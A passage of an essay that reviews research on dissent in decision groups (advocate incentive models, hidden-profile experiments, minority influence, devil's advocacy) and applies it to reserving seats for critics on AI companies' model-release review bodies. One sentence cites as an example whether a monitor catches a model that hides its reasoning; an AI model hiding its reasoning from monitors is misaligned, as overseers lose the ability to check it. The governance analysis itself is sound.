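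Two advocates solve the problem. One looks for danger and gets a bonus if the company withdraws the model. The other looks for evidence of readiness and gets a bonus if the company releases it. Each earns his bonus a quarter of the time, when he finds evidence and his opponent does not. If a search costs him 1, a bonus of 4 is just enough to make him search. The company then learns everything the two can find and, on average, pays no more than the searches cost.

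AI companies do not pay committee members according to their verdicts, and a bonus for blocking releases would be strange. But executives and product teams already act somewhat like advocates for release, since they gain when a model is released. The theory supports giving someone else an equally strong reason to look for danger. That person need not believe the model is dangerous, so a devil's advocate with the right reward would do. Someone who does believe it may cost less to hire, however. Kim (2014) extended the theory in *Partisan Advocates* and found that partisan investigators cost less to hire than impartial ones, presumably because they already care which side wins.

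Beniers and colleagues added the question of timing. If both advocates search at once and one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright and may give up. To keep him searching, the decision maker also has to pay him for preserving the status quo. If they search in turn, she can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. This costs less, but it delays the decision or leaves less time for each search. A review body could imitate this by asking the company for its full case for release before the dissenter starts work.

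The advocates in that version cannot hide what they find, an assumption Che and Kartik (2009) dropped in *Opinions as Incentives*. They considered a decision maker and an adviser who want the same thing but start with different beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. The adviser is no cleverer than anybody else and has no special access to evidence. She chooses how hard to search and can show or withhold what she finds, but she can't fake it.

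Suppose the chief executive must decide how many more weeks to test a model. He expects 4 weeks to be enough, while a dissenting adviser expects it to take 12. Both want to get the number right, and we measure the harm from an error by its square. If she finds no evidence, he will choose about 4 weeks, which she thinks is 8 too few. Suppose that any evidence she finds deserves the same weight as a person's prior belief. If it points to 12 weeks, as she expects, he will move to 8. That would cut the gap between his choice and the number she thinks is right from 8 weeks to 4, and the harm she expects from that gap from 64 to 16. An adviser who had agreed with him from the start would also want to reduce uncertainty, but she would have no gap to close.

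The same disagreement gives her a reason to hide evidence. Suppose her evidence points to 2 weeks. If she reports it, he will choose 3 weeks, whereas she, having started at 12, would now think 7 was right. She does better to say nothing, because he then stays at 4, which is closer to 7. He knows she might do this, so when she reports finding nothing, he suspects that she found something reassuring and allows less than 4 weeks. His suspicion gives her another reason to search, because he will allow less time if she comes back with nothing.

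Che and Kartik proved that an adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker searches harder but reveals less of what she finds. If her effort were fixed, he would do best with an adviser who shared his beliefs. But when she chooses her own effort, he always does better with one who disagrees at least slightly, because a slight disagreement gives her a reason to persuade him and leads her to hide very little. Che and Kartik did not prove that a large disagreement is better still, so reserving a seat for the company's fiercest critic would go beyond their result.

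The benefit also depends on how good the available evidence is. In the testing example, persuasion was worth 48 to the adviser, the difference between 64 and 16. If evidence deserved only a tenth of the weight and prior belief the rest, persuasion would be worth about 12. Disagreement should therefore motivate more work on questions that tests can settle, such as whether a monitor catches a model that hides its reasoning, than on whether AI will cause a catastrophe within three years.

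Their theory gives a reason to prefer a view-based seat to a constituency seat. An adviser who shares the decision maker's beliefs but has different interests does not expect evidence to move him toward the decision she prefers, so she lacks the motive to persuade. She may still look for evidence to avoid suspicion, but she also hides evidence, and a small difference of interests need not leave the decision maker better off. For example, an employee representative who agrees with the executives about the risks, but would lose more if the company failed, has little reason to investigate those risks.

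Differences in beliefs and in preferences can cancel out. Suppose the adviser expects more danger than the chief executive does but also dislikes delay more, so she always wants the model to have 4 weeks less testing than it needs. When the evidence points to 2 weeks, she believes 7 are necessary and wants 3, which is also what he would choose. She therefore has no reason to hide anything, but her beliefs still give her a reason to search for evidence. The nearest real equivalent may be a worried researcher who badly wants the company to succeed.

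Che and Kartik also found that an adviser searches less for evidence when she is given the decision. Once she can order 12 weeks of testing herself, she no longer needs evidence to get her way. In the invented example, the dissenter objects to the same 24 models whether she has to persuade her colleagues or can delay a release alone. But with the power to delay, she might investigate less and object on weaker grounds, which would raise the ratio above 3. Che and Kartik compared only complete control with none, though, and a right to delay lies between the two.

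Their result is hard to apply to a guaranteed seat for two further reasons. First, their decision maker is one person, which resembles a chief executive with an advisory group more than a committee that votes. Second, they calculated the adviser's value to him using his own beliefs about what is likely. If those beliefs are badly wrong, he may undervalue the adviser he most needs. A supporter of guaranteed seats could say that this is why a rule, rather than the decision maker, should choose the adviser, but the theory does not prove that the rule would choose better.

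*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) examines disagreement between a decision maker, who chooses a project and has better information, and an implementer, who carries it out. Each has a favourite project. If they share a favourite, the decision maker can choose it regardless of the evidence and still count on the implementer's enthusiasm. If their favourites differ, the decision maker has more reason to follow the evidence, and his choice is more credible when he does. The disadvantage is that people work less hard on projects they dislike.

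This theory fits an internal group better than a board committee. The leaders on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have staff who build and test safeguards, and an executive who ignored their evidence would risk half-hearted work from them. A part-time director has no such work to withhold. The theory also suggests that an AI company can benefit from sceptical engineers even if none of them sits on a board or review body.

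### Does diversity beat ability?

Supporters of mixed groups often cite a theorem from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). The theorem concerns a pool of people searching for the best solution to a hard problem. Each person has a method for improving on a solution and gets stuck when the method finds nothing better. No single method always reaches the best solution, but whenever one person gets stuck short of it, somebody else in the pool can improve on the result. Members of a group drawn from the pool take turns, each starting from the best solution so far.

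Under these assumptions, a large enough group chosen at random from a large enough pool does better than a group of the best individual performers. This is because the best performers in a very large pool are nearly identical, so they all get stuck in the same places. Suppose the best method for finding faults in a model detects 80 out of 100. Ten reviewers who use it will find the same 80. Adding a weaker reviewer who finds only 50 faults, including 15 that the others missed, raises the total to 95.

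The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is close to trivial once one removes the technicalities and corrects some errors. Its assumptions guarantee that the diverse group can always make progress, while the group of top performers amounts to one person copied many times, so it is hardly surprising that the diverse group does better. She also objected that Hong and Page's computer simulations were unrelated to the theorem and did not support its social applications.

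*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, rejects her mathematical objections to Hong and Page's theorem as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, but credits her with showing how much the result depends on randomness. Even if the theorem is valid, its practical value is open to doubt, because the proof does not show that real groups meet its conditions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication of Hong and Page's simulations and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the simulations give no reliable evidence of when it does.

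Even if the theorem applied to AI companies, it would be of little use in judging a single guaranteed seat, because it compares whole groups and doesn't estimate what one different member adds to four similar ones. It also concerns diversity of methods, whereas a view-based seat selects for a conclusion. Two reviewers may run the same tests and disagree about whether to release the model, or run different tests and agree. A company that wanted the benefit Hong and Page describe would reserve the seat for someone who tests models differently from the others, whatever that person thinks of the release.

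Hong and Page also assume that everyone recognises a better solution when they see it. That may hold for a software bug that anyone can reproduce, but it doesn't hold for the fifth member's objection to GPT-6 Astra, because the other four members have seen the same fall in flags and think it is good news.

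## Does a dissenter improve group decisions in experiments?

Psychologists can measure how often a group recognises a correct minority by giving it a decision with a known best answer and dividing the facts among its members. Groups usually do badly at these tasks. In one large experiment, a single dissenter made groups several times more likely to choose the best answer, but in a similar experiment, a dissenter barely helped.

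### How a group can miss what its members know

Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether to release a model, based on eleven equally important facts. All three know the four facts that favour release. The other seven favour delay, but only one of those was in the shared briefing. Each reviewer learned a different two of the remaining six from her own work. Each therefore knows four facts for release and three for delay, and prefers release, even though together they know seven for delay. This is a hidden profile, because nobody can see the best choice until the reviewers pool what they know.

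Reviewers may not pool their information. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduces the problem with the same arithmetic and gives two reasons to expect failure. People tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up instead of one. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all three comes up 78% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 40% of the time. On average, the discussion will then include 3.1 facts for release and 3.2 for delay, so the case for delay loses almost all of its advantage even if nobody favours facts that support her own side.

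Stasser and Titus tested this with students at Miami University, who met in groups of four to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. When every member had read the full descriptions of the candidates, 83% of 18 groups chose the best one. When each member had read only part of the descriptions, 18% of 38 groups did, although the members could have reconstructed the full descriptions by sharing what they had read.

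The two psychologists expected disagreement to help by making people argue and so bring out more facts. In some groups, the partial descriptions pushed all four members towards the same wrong candidate. In others, they pushed two members towards one wrong candidate and two towards another. Only 12% of the divided groups chose correctly, compared with 24% of the groups pushed towards a single candidate. With about 20 groups of each kind, the difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that disagreement helps.

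Lone dissenters did even worse, and their candidate won in none of the 25 groups that began with three members against one. Some of those dissenters were wrong, so some of the groups were right to resist. But a correct member seems to have needed an ally, since all seven groups that chose the best candidate from partial descriptions had started with at least two members who preferred him.

Later researchers have confirmed that groups find hidden profiles hard. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group* reports their finding that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same facts.

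### One dissenter in a group of three

The partial descriptions in the 1985 experiment often failed to produce the disagreement that Stasser and Titus intended. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) report in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that at most 15 of the 57 groups began with the planned mix of preferences. For their own experiment, they therefore asked people what they preferred first, then used the answers to compose the groups.

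The researchers analysed 135 groups of three students, who acted as a committee choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or being a know-it-all. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. In the hidden-profile groups, each member's information sheet listed three good and three bad attributes for the best candidate, but four good and two bad for each of the others. After studying the sheets for 25 minutes, the students stated a preference and handed them back. The researchers then told each group that one candidate was clearly best when all the members' information was combined, and asked for a unanimous decision.

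| Members' preferences before the discussion | Did one member prefer the best candidate? | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All three had complete information | Most members did | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | No | 7% |
| Two agreed and one dissented | No | 28% |
| All three disagreed | No | 25% |
| Two agreed and one dissented | Yes, the dissenter | 65% |
| All three disagreed | Yes | 59% |

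Among groups that began with disagreement, whether one member dissented or all three disagreed, 26% succeeded when everyone began with a wrong preference and 62% when one member began with the right one. Groups with a lone dissenter, right or wrong, succeeded about as often (44%) as groups in which all three disagreed (43%).

Surprisingly, dissent helped even when the dissenter was mistaken. Twelve of the 46 groups with a mistaken dissenter chose the right candidate, compared with 2 of the 28 groups that began in agreement. Nobody in those twelve groups had preferred that candidate at the start, so averaging or voting on the original preferences could not have produced the choice. But the evidence is thin, because the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if one more group with a dissenter had chosen wrongly.

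The benefit of a correct dissenter is much better established, though the researchers could not randomly assign people to that role. In a trial of the materials, only 11% of students preferred the best candidate after reading a misleading sheet. These students may have been better judges or more persuasive than the rest, so some of the improvement may have come from their ability rather than their disagreement.

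These dissenters had no more information than their colleagues and could not have proved their case alone, yet they prevailed in 65% of the groups where they faced two people who agreed with each other. The earlier release example assumed that the selective dissenter persuaded her colleagues of half her sound objections. That seems cautious compared with this result, but optimistic compared with the 25 groups in which no lone member prevailed.

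In the videotaped discussions, groups with some disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed from the start talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. The groups with disagreement also repeated facts about twice as often. One group in full agreement mentioned no facts. Its members stated their preferences, saw that they matched and chose the wrong pilot.

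Disagreement also made the discussions more balanced. Members who agreed tended to repeat facts that everybody already knew or that favoured the speaker's own choice. Dissent roughly halved this bias, mostly by changing which facts people repeated. It hardly changed which facts they first raised, probably because nobody could know before speaking whether the others had read the same facts.

The groups that chose the best candidate were largely those that had discussed that candidate thoroughly. Groups whose members all favored the same rival mentioned 46% of the facts about the best candidate. The figure was 58% when members disagreed but none favored the best candidate, whether there was one dissenter or everyone favored a different rival, apparently because their longer discussions eventually got to the best candidate too. It was 77% when one member favored the best candidate, because that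 member kept bringing the candidate up.

Longer meetings alone may not give a committee the same benefit. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more discussion did not improve decisions in several other hidden-profile experiments, and they suspect that groups need both more discussion and less bias. Their own experiment can't settle this, because they varied the preferences in each group but not how long it talked.

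### When one dissenter was not enough

Several of the same researchers had found much less benefit in an earlier experiment. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) asked groups of three to choose a professor from three candidates. None of the groups that began in agreement chose correctly. Groups with one dissenter made more use of facts that only one member knew, but only 5% of them chose correctly. When all three members preferred different candidates, 50% did. With three candidates, complete disagreement meant that one member always preferred the right one, so the experiment could not separate the value of disagreement from the value of having a correct member.

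Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think one dissenter helped the pilot committees more than the professor committees because the pilot case was clearer. The best pilot had four more good points than bad ones, while each rival had two more bad than good, a gap of six. The best professor had three more good points than bad, while each rival had equal numbers, a gap of three. A group therefore had to bring out more of the facts to identify the best professor. One dissenter may prompt enough discussion to settle a clear case but not a close one.

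A release decision is likely to resemble the choice of professor. The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, for example, was mixed even after OpenAI had assembled it. If one more fact would settle the decision, a dissenter who merely prolongs the discussion will bring it out only by luck.

Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, tried a modified version of the pilot task on 30 groups whose members already knew one another. In the dissenting groups, he gave each member a sheet that favoured a different wrong candidate. Dissent did not reliably improve decisions across the 30 groups. Klocke had trained two thirds of them to avoid common mistakes. Among the ten untrained groups, the five with dissent did somewhat better than the five without, but ten groups are too few to confirm the earlier benefit or rule it out.

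His more useful finding is that dissent made people argue more one-sidedly but think more fairly. Members of dissenting groups mentioned a larger share of facts supporting their own candidate, but their recall and their later accounts of their reasoning suggest that they gave more weight to facts on the other side. In these groups, each member heard the case against her candidate from someone who preferred another.

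Klocke suggests that people argue one-sidedly when they hold a firm preference. In the 2006 experiment, the information sheets favoured three wrong candidates equally, so members who chose different ones probably had only slight preferences and could easily doubt their choice when they learned that others disagreed. Klocke's participants each had a clear favourite and used the facts to defend it. People who have worked on AI safety for years probably hold firmer views than either group of students, so their discussions may be more one-sided, even if the listeners learn something from them.

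Klocke's groups made better decisions when members weighed the facts more fairly, but not when they mentioned more facts. His training also led groups to mention more facts but did not improve their choices. Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still miss a hidden profile after exchanging every relevant fact, because people discount evidence against their first preference. Even if a company gave a dissenter unlimited time to present her evidence, she might therefore change nobody's mind.

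### How a minority can lose and still have influence

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici argued that minorities influence people differently from majorities. In a 1969 experiment, he and two colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were secretly working for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, the other four said "green" about 8% of the time. When the two called some slides green and others blue, the figure was about 1%. A consistent minority could evidently influence people even when it was obviously wrong.

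Moscovici's explanation is that people who disagree with a majority compare themselves with the others and may go along in public to avoid standing out. He argued that they have no such reason to give in to a minority, but they wonder why anyone would hold an unpopular position so firmly, so they examine the evidence for the minority's view and for their own. Some come to agree with the minority in private, possibly long after the discussion has ended.

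The psychologist Charlan Nemeth proposed that a minority can improve people's thinking without persuading them. On her account, people who face a majority think mainly about the majority's position, while a minority prompts them to reconsider the whole problem, including options that neither side has proposed. In a 1983 experiment by Nemeth and Joel Wachtler, people looked for a simple figure hidden inside more complicated drawings. Those who had heard a minority give unusual answers found more correct answers that nobody had mentioned, while those who had heard a majority give the same answers tended to copy them.

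Nemeth's account would explain why 12 groups in the pilot experiment found a candidate whom none of their members had preferred. But under both theories, the majority should change more than the minority, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found no such difference. Everyone in a group with a dissenter, including the dissenter, raised more facts and showed less bias. The researchers suggest that a person outnumbered two to one may not feel like a minority, or that people changed sides during the discussion.

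Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, offered a simpler account, in which majorities and minorities influence people in the same way. Influence is the product of people's strength (such as their status or expertise), their closeness in space or time, and their number. Each additional person adds less than the one before. If influence grew with the square root of the number, for example, four colleagues would have twice the influence of one dissenter, and she could match them if she had twice their strength. On this view, an AI company should care more about whether the dissenter is a recognised expert who attends in person than about whether she never wavers.

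In 1994, Wendy Wood and colleagues examined 97 studies of minority influence. Minorities that seemed consistent had more influence, as Moscovici predicted. Minorities affected people's answers most when those answers were private and concerned a related subject, and less when they were public or concerned the question in dispute. This supports the idea that a losing minority can change how others think, but it is less encouraging for a review body, where members vote in front of one another on the question the dissenter has raised. The dissenter's influence might appear months later, when a colleague asks for a test that nobody would have requested before.

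A guaranteed seat might also reduce the attention that a consistent minority attracts, because colleagues who know that the charter reserves the seat for a critic can attribute her persistence to the charter. Klocke mentions that an opposing opinion makes people think harder partly because it surprises them. A seat reserved for a particular view makes the opinion predictable, although the evidence behind it may still be new.

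### Disagreement in working teams

In a 2001 study of existing teams, Carsten De Dreu and Michael West found that teams with more minority dissent produced more innovations, but only if their members took a large part in decisions. A plausible reason is that dissent produces ideas, but these become innovations only if people can discuss and develop them. If so, an AI company that gives a critic a seat but decides before the meeting would gain little.

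The result is limited as evidence about release decisions. De Dreu and West measured innovation, and a novel decision can still be a bad one. They also relied on people's own reports of how much dissent there was. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that such ratings may reflect people's theories about good teamwork, since team members may remember their arguments as useful dissent if the team succeeded and as quarrels if it failed.

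A larger body of research covers task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, as opposed to personal friction, or relationship conflict. According to Yuan, Yin and Sun in *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, the field grew out of the hope that task conflict would improve teams. The first meta-analysis, by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), instead found a correlation of about −0.23 between task conflict and team performance, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect negative one. They suggested that a little conflict makes people think, but more of it overloads them.

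de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, had 116 studies of 8,880 groups to work with and found a correlation of almost exactly zero. Behind the average, the results varied with the kind of team. Task conflict had a more favourable relation to performance in top management teams than in others, and in studies that measured decision quality or financial results instead of overall performance. It was also more favourable where disagreement about the work seldom came with personal friction.

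All three conditions could apply to a board committee, which is senior, exists to make decisions and may have civil members. But these findings are correlations. Conflict could look harmful because failing teams may argue more, or useful because confident teams may feel free to argue. The studies also measured how much a team disagreed, so they can't show what happens when a company adds one dissenter by rule. If a new member's objections lead mostly to personal friction, the same research suggests that results would be worse.

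### From choosing a pilot to releasing a model

Hidden-profile experiments create cases in which most members begin with the wrong answer. They are useful for testing whether dissent can prevent an error, but poorly suited to measuring how often it causes one. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups, no dissenter opposed a majority that was right. A committee that reviews real models does not know whether its majority is right.

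Suppose a committee's majority is wrong about 5 models in 100, and a dissenter raises its success rate in those cases from 7% to 26%, as dissent among mistaken members did for the pilot committees. She corrects about one decision in 100. If she also talks the committee out of a correct decision in 1 of the other 95 cases, she causes about as many errors as she prevents. The experiments do not show how often a dissenter would do that. Even then, she may be worth having if the errors she prevents are unsafe releases and the ones she causes are delays.

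A dissenter can help a group pool facts only if its members know different facts. If all five members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have read the same company briefing and know nothing else about the model, there are no unshared facts for a dissenter to draw out. The company's Safety Advisory Group is more like the groups in the experiments, since each member may know about a problem that the others don't.

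It matters less that most participants were students. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on decisions by heart specialists, describes clinical teams that made significantly more wrong diagnoses when the relevant facts were spread among their members. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues studied 201 employees and managers and found that real disagreement reduced the tendency to look only for information that supported the option their group favoured. They did not measure whether the groups decided well.

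Students might also do badly because they have little to gain from success (the pilot committees could win a music voucher), but paying people more does not seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups with financial incentives still chose the inferior option most of the time, chiefly because members misremembered facts. Colleagues could correct mistakes about shared facts, but not about facts that only one member had read. Reviewers at an AI company can keep their documents open during the meeting, which should prevent many such errors and might leave less for a dissenter to improve.

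The decision rule may matter more than either. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues required unanimity, as most earlier hidden-profile researchers had, so two members who agreed could not outvote the third. They had to persuade her, give in or find another candidate. A committee that decides by majority can end the discussion as soon as it has the votes. The 65% success rate of correct lone dissenters may therefore overstate what such a dissenter would achieve without the power to block the majority's choice.

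The dissenter in those groups also faced only two people. She would probably find it harder to speak alone against four, and harder still if the four included her employer. A company employee may risk a promotion by disagreeing, whereas the students risked nothing by disagreeing with strangers for half an hour. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues stress that disagreement is useless if nobody expresses it, and that members of real organisations often keep dissenting views to themselves. They therefore prefer a committee whose members all disagree to one with a single dissenter, even though the two did equally well in the laboratory.

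Members of a review body also get to know one another. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, had groups of three try to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When each member had some unique clues, groups of acquaintances and groups of two acquaintances and a stranger both did better than groups of strangers. Acquaintances pooled their clues, while strangers tended to combine the opinions they had arrived with. This is encouraging for a newcomer who joins an established committee, but it concerns a first meeting, and none of these experiments tested groups that had listened to the same dissenter for two years.

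Review bodies also lack the assurance the pilot committees had that one option was clearly best and that the combined facts would reveal it. That assurance gives people a reason to keep looking after they have agreed. Jarrett (2009) describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups in which groups did better on problems with a correct answer than on problems that called for a consensus of opinion. An AI company could come closer to the laboratory conditions by testing committees on old cases. It could give them the evidence that was available before release, both for models whose faults came out later and for models that proved sound, and compare the verdicts of committees with and without a dissenter. This would also show how often the dissenter turned a correct majority against a safe model.

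## Does the dissenter have to believe the objection?

The lone dissenters in the hidden-profile experiments believed what they argued. An AI company could get disagreement more easily by asking an existing committee member to argue against each release. Groups that assign someone to object seem to make better decisions than groups that only look for agreement, but people think less openly when they know the objector is playing an assigned role. This matters for a guaranteed seat too, because colleagues may see even a sincere holder as someone whose job is to object.

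The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church. Charlan Nemeth, the psychologist who argued that a minority can improve people's thinking without persuading them, tells the story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. In 1587 the Church began having an official argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent, while "God's advocate" argued in favour. It abolished the traditional role in 1983, when it streamlined the procedure. But when it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest critics, to argue against her. It heard him and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

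### What assigned critics achieve

Researchers who study business strategy have tested two ways of building disagreement into a meeting. In a typical experiment, half of a group writes a plan and lists the assumptions behind it. Under devil's advocacy, the other half attacks the plan and its assumptions. Under dialectical inquiry, the other half starts from opposite assumptions and writes a rival plan. The whole group then debates until it agrees on a recommendation.

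In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with discussion aimed at consensus. Groups that used either method made better recommendations than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

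In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) used new data to explain the improvement. Groups that used either conflict method made better recommendations than their average member did, while consensus groups, which used ordinary discussion, showed no detectable gain over theirs.

Dialectical inquiry may have a long-term advantage that matters to a safety committee. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business students and experienced managers ran companies in a simulation. Dialectical inquiry left their companies better placed for the long term than either devil's advocacy or consensus, and participants liked it more, which contradicts the earlier experiments. If a committee used it to review a model, the dissenter would have to propose an alternative, such as a month of use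 by selected customers, as well as list the dangers of a release.

Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart, he found that individuals who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe both methods as better than "expert-based approaches", in which people receive an expert's advice without criticism of it.

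Uncriticised advice is an easy standard to beat, but a realistic one. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, receives recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group. Schwenk's result suggests that he would judge them better if someone attached a critique, even one whose writer privately agreed with the group. The result is weaker evidence about a five-person committee, where the critic has to argue with colleagues in person.

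### How people react to a role

Nemeth had doubted for years that role-play could reproduce the effects of real disagreement, and in 2001 she and her colleagues published two experiments on the question. In the first, groups of four considered how much to award an accident victim for pain and suffering. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could replace every message with a script. Each participant favoured a low award, under $150,000, and learned that at least two of the others did too. In some groups, the remaining member also agreed. In others, that member argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases.

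Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position than the sincere dissenter's group did. Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate has the opposite of the intended effect, because listeners convince themselves that they were right all along.

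That goes further than her comparison allows. A devil's advocate may well be worse than a sincere dissenter but still better than no dissenter. To show that the role does harm, a study would have to find that people defend their position more with a devil's advocate than with no dissenter. The question also had no correct answer, so someone who thought of five more reasons for a low award was not necessarily making a mistake.

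The second experiment casts more doubt on guaranteed seats. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the first disagreed with the position she argued, did not know what the second believed, and knew that the third agreed with the position she argued. Each group of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same script in every condition. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

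People who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions. None of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference, including the one who believed her own arguments. She differed from the sincere dissenter only in that somebody had asked her to play the role. She expressed the same opinion in the same words, and the group knew she meant it.

Nemeth's explanation is that people treat an argument differently when they cannot win it. They have little reason to try to persuade someone who is playing a part, so they don't have to work out why she might be wrong. But a sincere dissenter who persists forces them to consider that they may be mistaken.

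The researchers used identical scripts, which isolated how listeners react to the role but excluded any difference in how well people argue. Sincere dissenters probably argue better in practice. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to defend positions they did not hold and fell back on superficial objections. A real devil's advocate, unlike a script, can also answer a question or notice that a reply makes no sense.

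### Thoughts and decisions

Nemeth's participants listed thoughts and ideas, while a review body has to make decisions. Two other experiments come closer to that, and both combined real disagreement with an assigned role. *Productive conflict in group decision making* tested groups of employees and managers, some of which were told to use devil's advocacy whether or not their members really disagreed. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to make the search for information less one-sided. Confidence seems to explain part of the difference, presumably because people become less sure of themselves when a colleague really disagrees.

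Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to put more money into a failing project. They formed groups of three, some with real disagreement and some without, and assigned a devil's advocate to some groups of each kind. Over a series of decisions, groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate became less inclined to escalate, perhaps because members who already had doubts felt permitted to express them. An AI company that has spent months fixing a model that keeps failing its tests faces a similar temptation to carry on, although that is sometimes the right choice.

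| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus | Recommendations | Both conflict methods beat consensus |
| Nemeth's accident study | Sincere dissent, assigned dissent and none | Thoughts | Sincere dissent led to more balanced thinking than assigned dissent |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Sincere dissent and three kinds of assigned dissent | Number and quality of ideas | Sincere dissent did best |
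| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | Real disagreement and devil's advocacy | Search for information | Real disagreement reduced bias more |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Real disagreement and devil's advocacy, alone and together | Decisions about money | Escalation fell in groups that had both |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Schweiger and his colleagues found that assigned dissent worked better than no organised dissent, while Nemeth found that it worked less well than sincere dissent. The procedures also differed. In the strategy experiments, half the group worked out a critique and the whole group had to deal with it before finishing. Nemeth's devil's advocate was one person typing objections, which the others could ignore.

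None of the five studies shows that a sincere dissenter leads a group to the right answer more often than an assigned one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used a task with a right answer and found that real dissent helped, but they did not compare it with a devil's advocate. Balanced thinking and a wider search for information should improve decisions, but better discussion may not always lead to a better vote. Klocke's groups did not decide better when they mentioned more facts.

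### A sincere dissenter whom everyone expects

Of the people in these experiments, the devil's advocate who believed her own arguments comes closest to a member in a view-based seat. That member's colleagues know her opinion, and they also know she was chosen for it. If they react as Nemeth's participants did, her sincerity will not be enough to make them think.

Nemeth would probably resist that conclusion. She treats Hitchens as an authentic dissenter and suspects that he made the Church examine the evidence more carefully. Yet the Church knew his opinion and asked him to argue it, much as the experimenter did with the devil's advocate who believed the objection. Perhaps the difference is that Hitchens had attacked Mother Teresa long before anyone invited him, whereas the advocate in the experiment had no such history. If so, a company that gives a seat to a well-known critic would be in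 the Church's position. But Nemeth offers no evidence about how Hitchens affected the people who heard him, so this is a guess.

A member in a view-based seat can also approve a release, which a devil's advocate can't do. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in ten is unsafe and a critic objects to 90% of unsafe models and 60% of safe ones. When she objects, the chance that the model is unsafe rises only from 10% to 14%, so her colleagues are right not to be very alarmed. When she doesn't object, it falls to 2.7%. Colleagues learn most from a predictable critic when she does something unexpected, and a devil's advocate gives them no such information because he objects to every model.

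Her colleagues can therefore discount her objections. If she usually objects, they can sensibly give little weight to the bare fact that she does so again, but they would be wrong to give equally little weight to a new test result because she presented it. A dissenter who expects to be discounted has all the more reason to bring a result that anyone can check, since that evidence would not depend on her reputation.

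Very little direct evidence shows how committees treat a member they expect to dissent. Nemeth's participants met a stranger once, through a screen, and had no vote afterwards. Her experiments show that labelling someone a "devil's advocate" can weaken their objection, but she did not test the label "member appointed under the charter". Nor did she test whether colleagues discount a member who has objected to six releases in a row, or trust her more after one of her warnings proves correct.

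The evidence gives a company some reason to appoint a critic without a rule that makes criticism part of the role, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Paul Christiano. The drawback is that his successor need not be a critic. His colleagues may still expect him to object, but he can support a release without seeming to abandon the purpose of his appointment, and they can try to persuade him.

### Can a language model play the part?

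A language model can object at every meeting without getting tired, offending anyone or risking its career. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model in this role with 350 people in 120 groups. Each group, usually of three, predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants first made their own predictions, then saw a separate AI system's prediction and discussed the case. In most groups, a devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5 joined the discussion. It challenged either the group's majority view or the AI system's prediction, and either asked three questions at the start or kept responding throughout.

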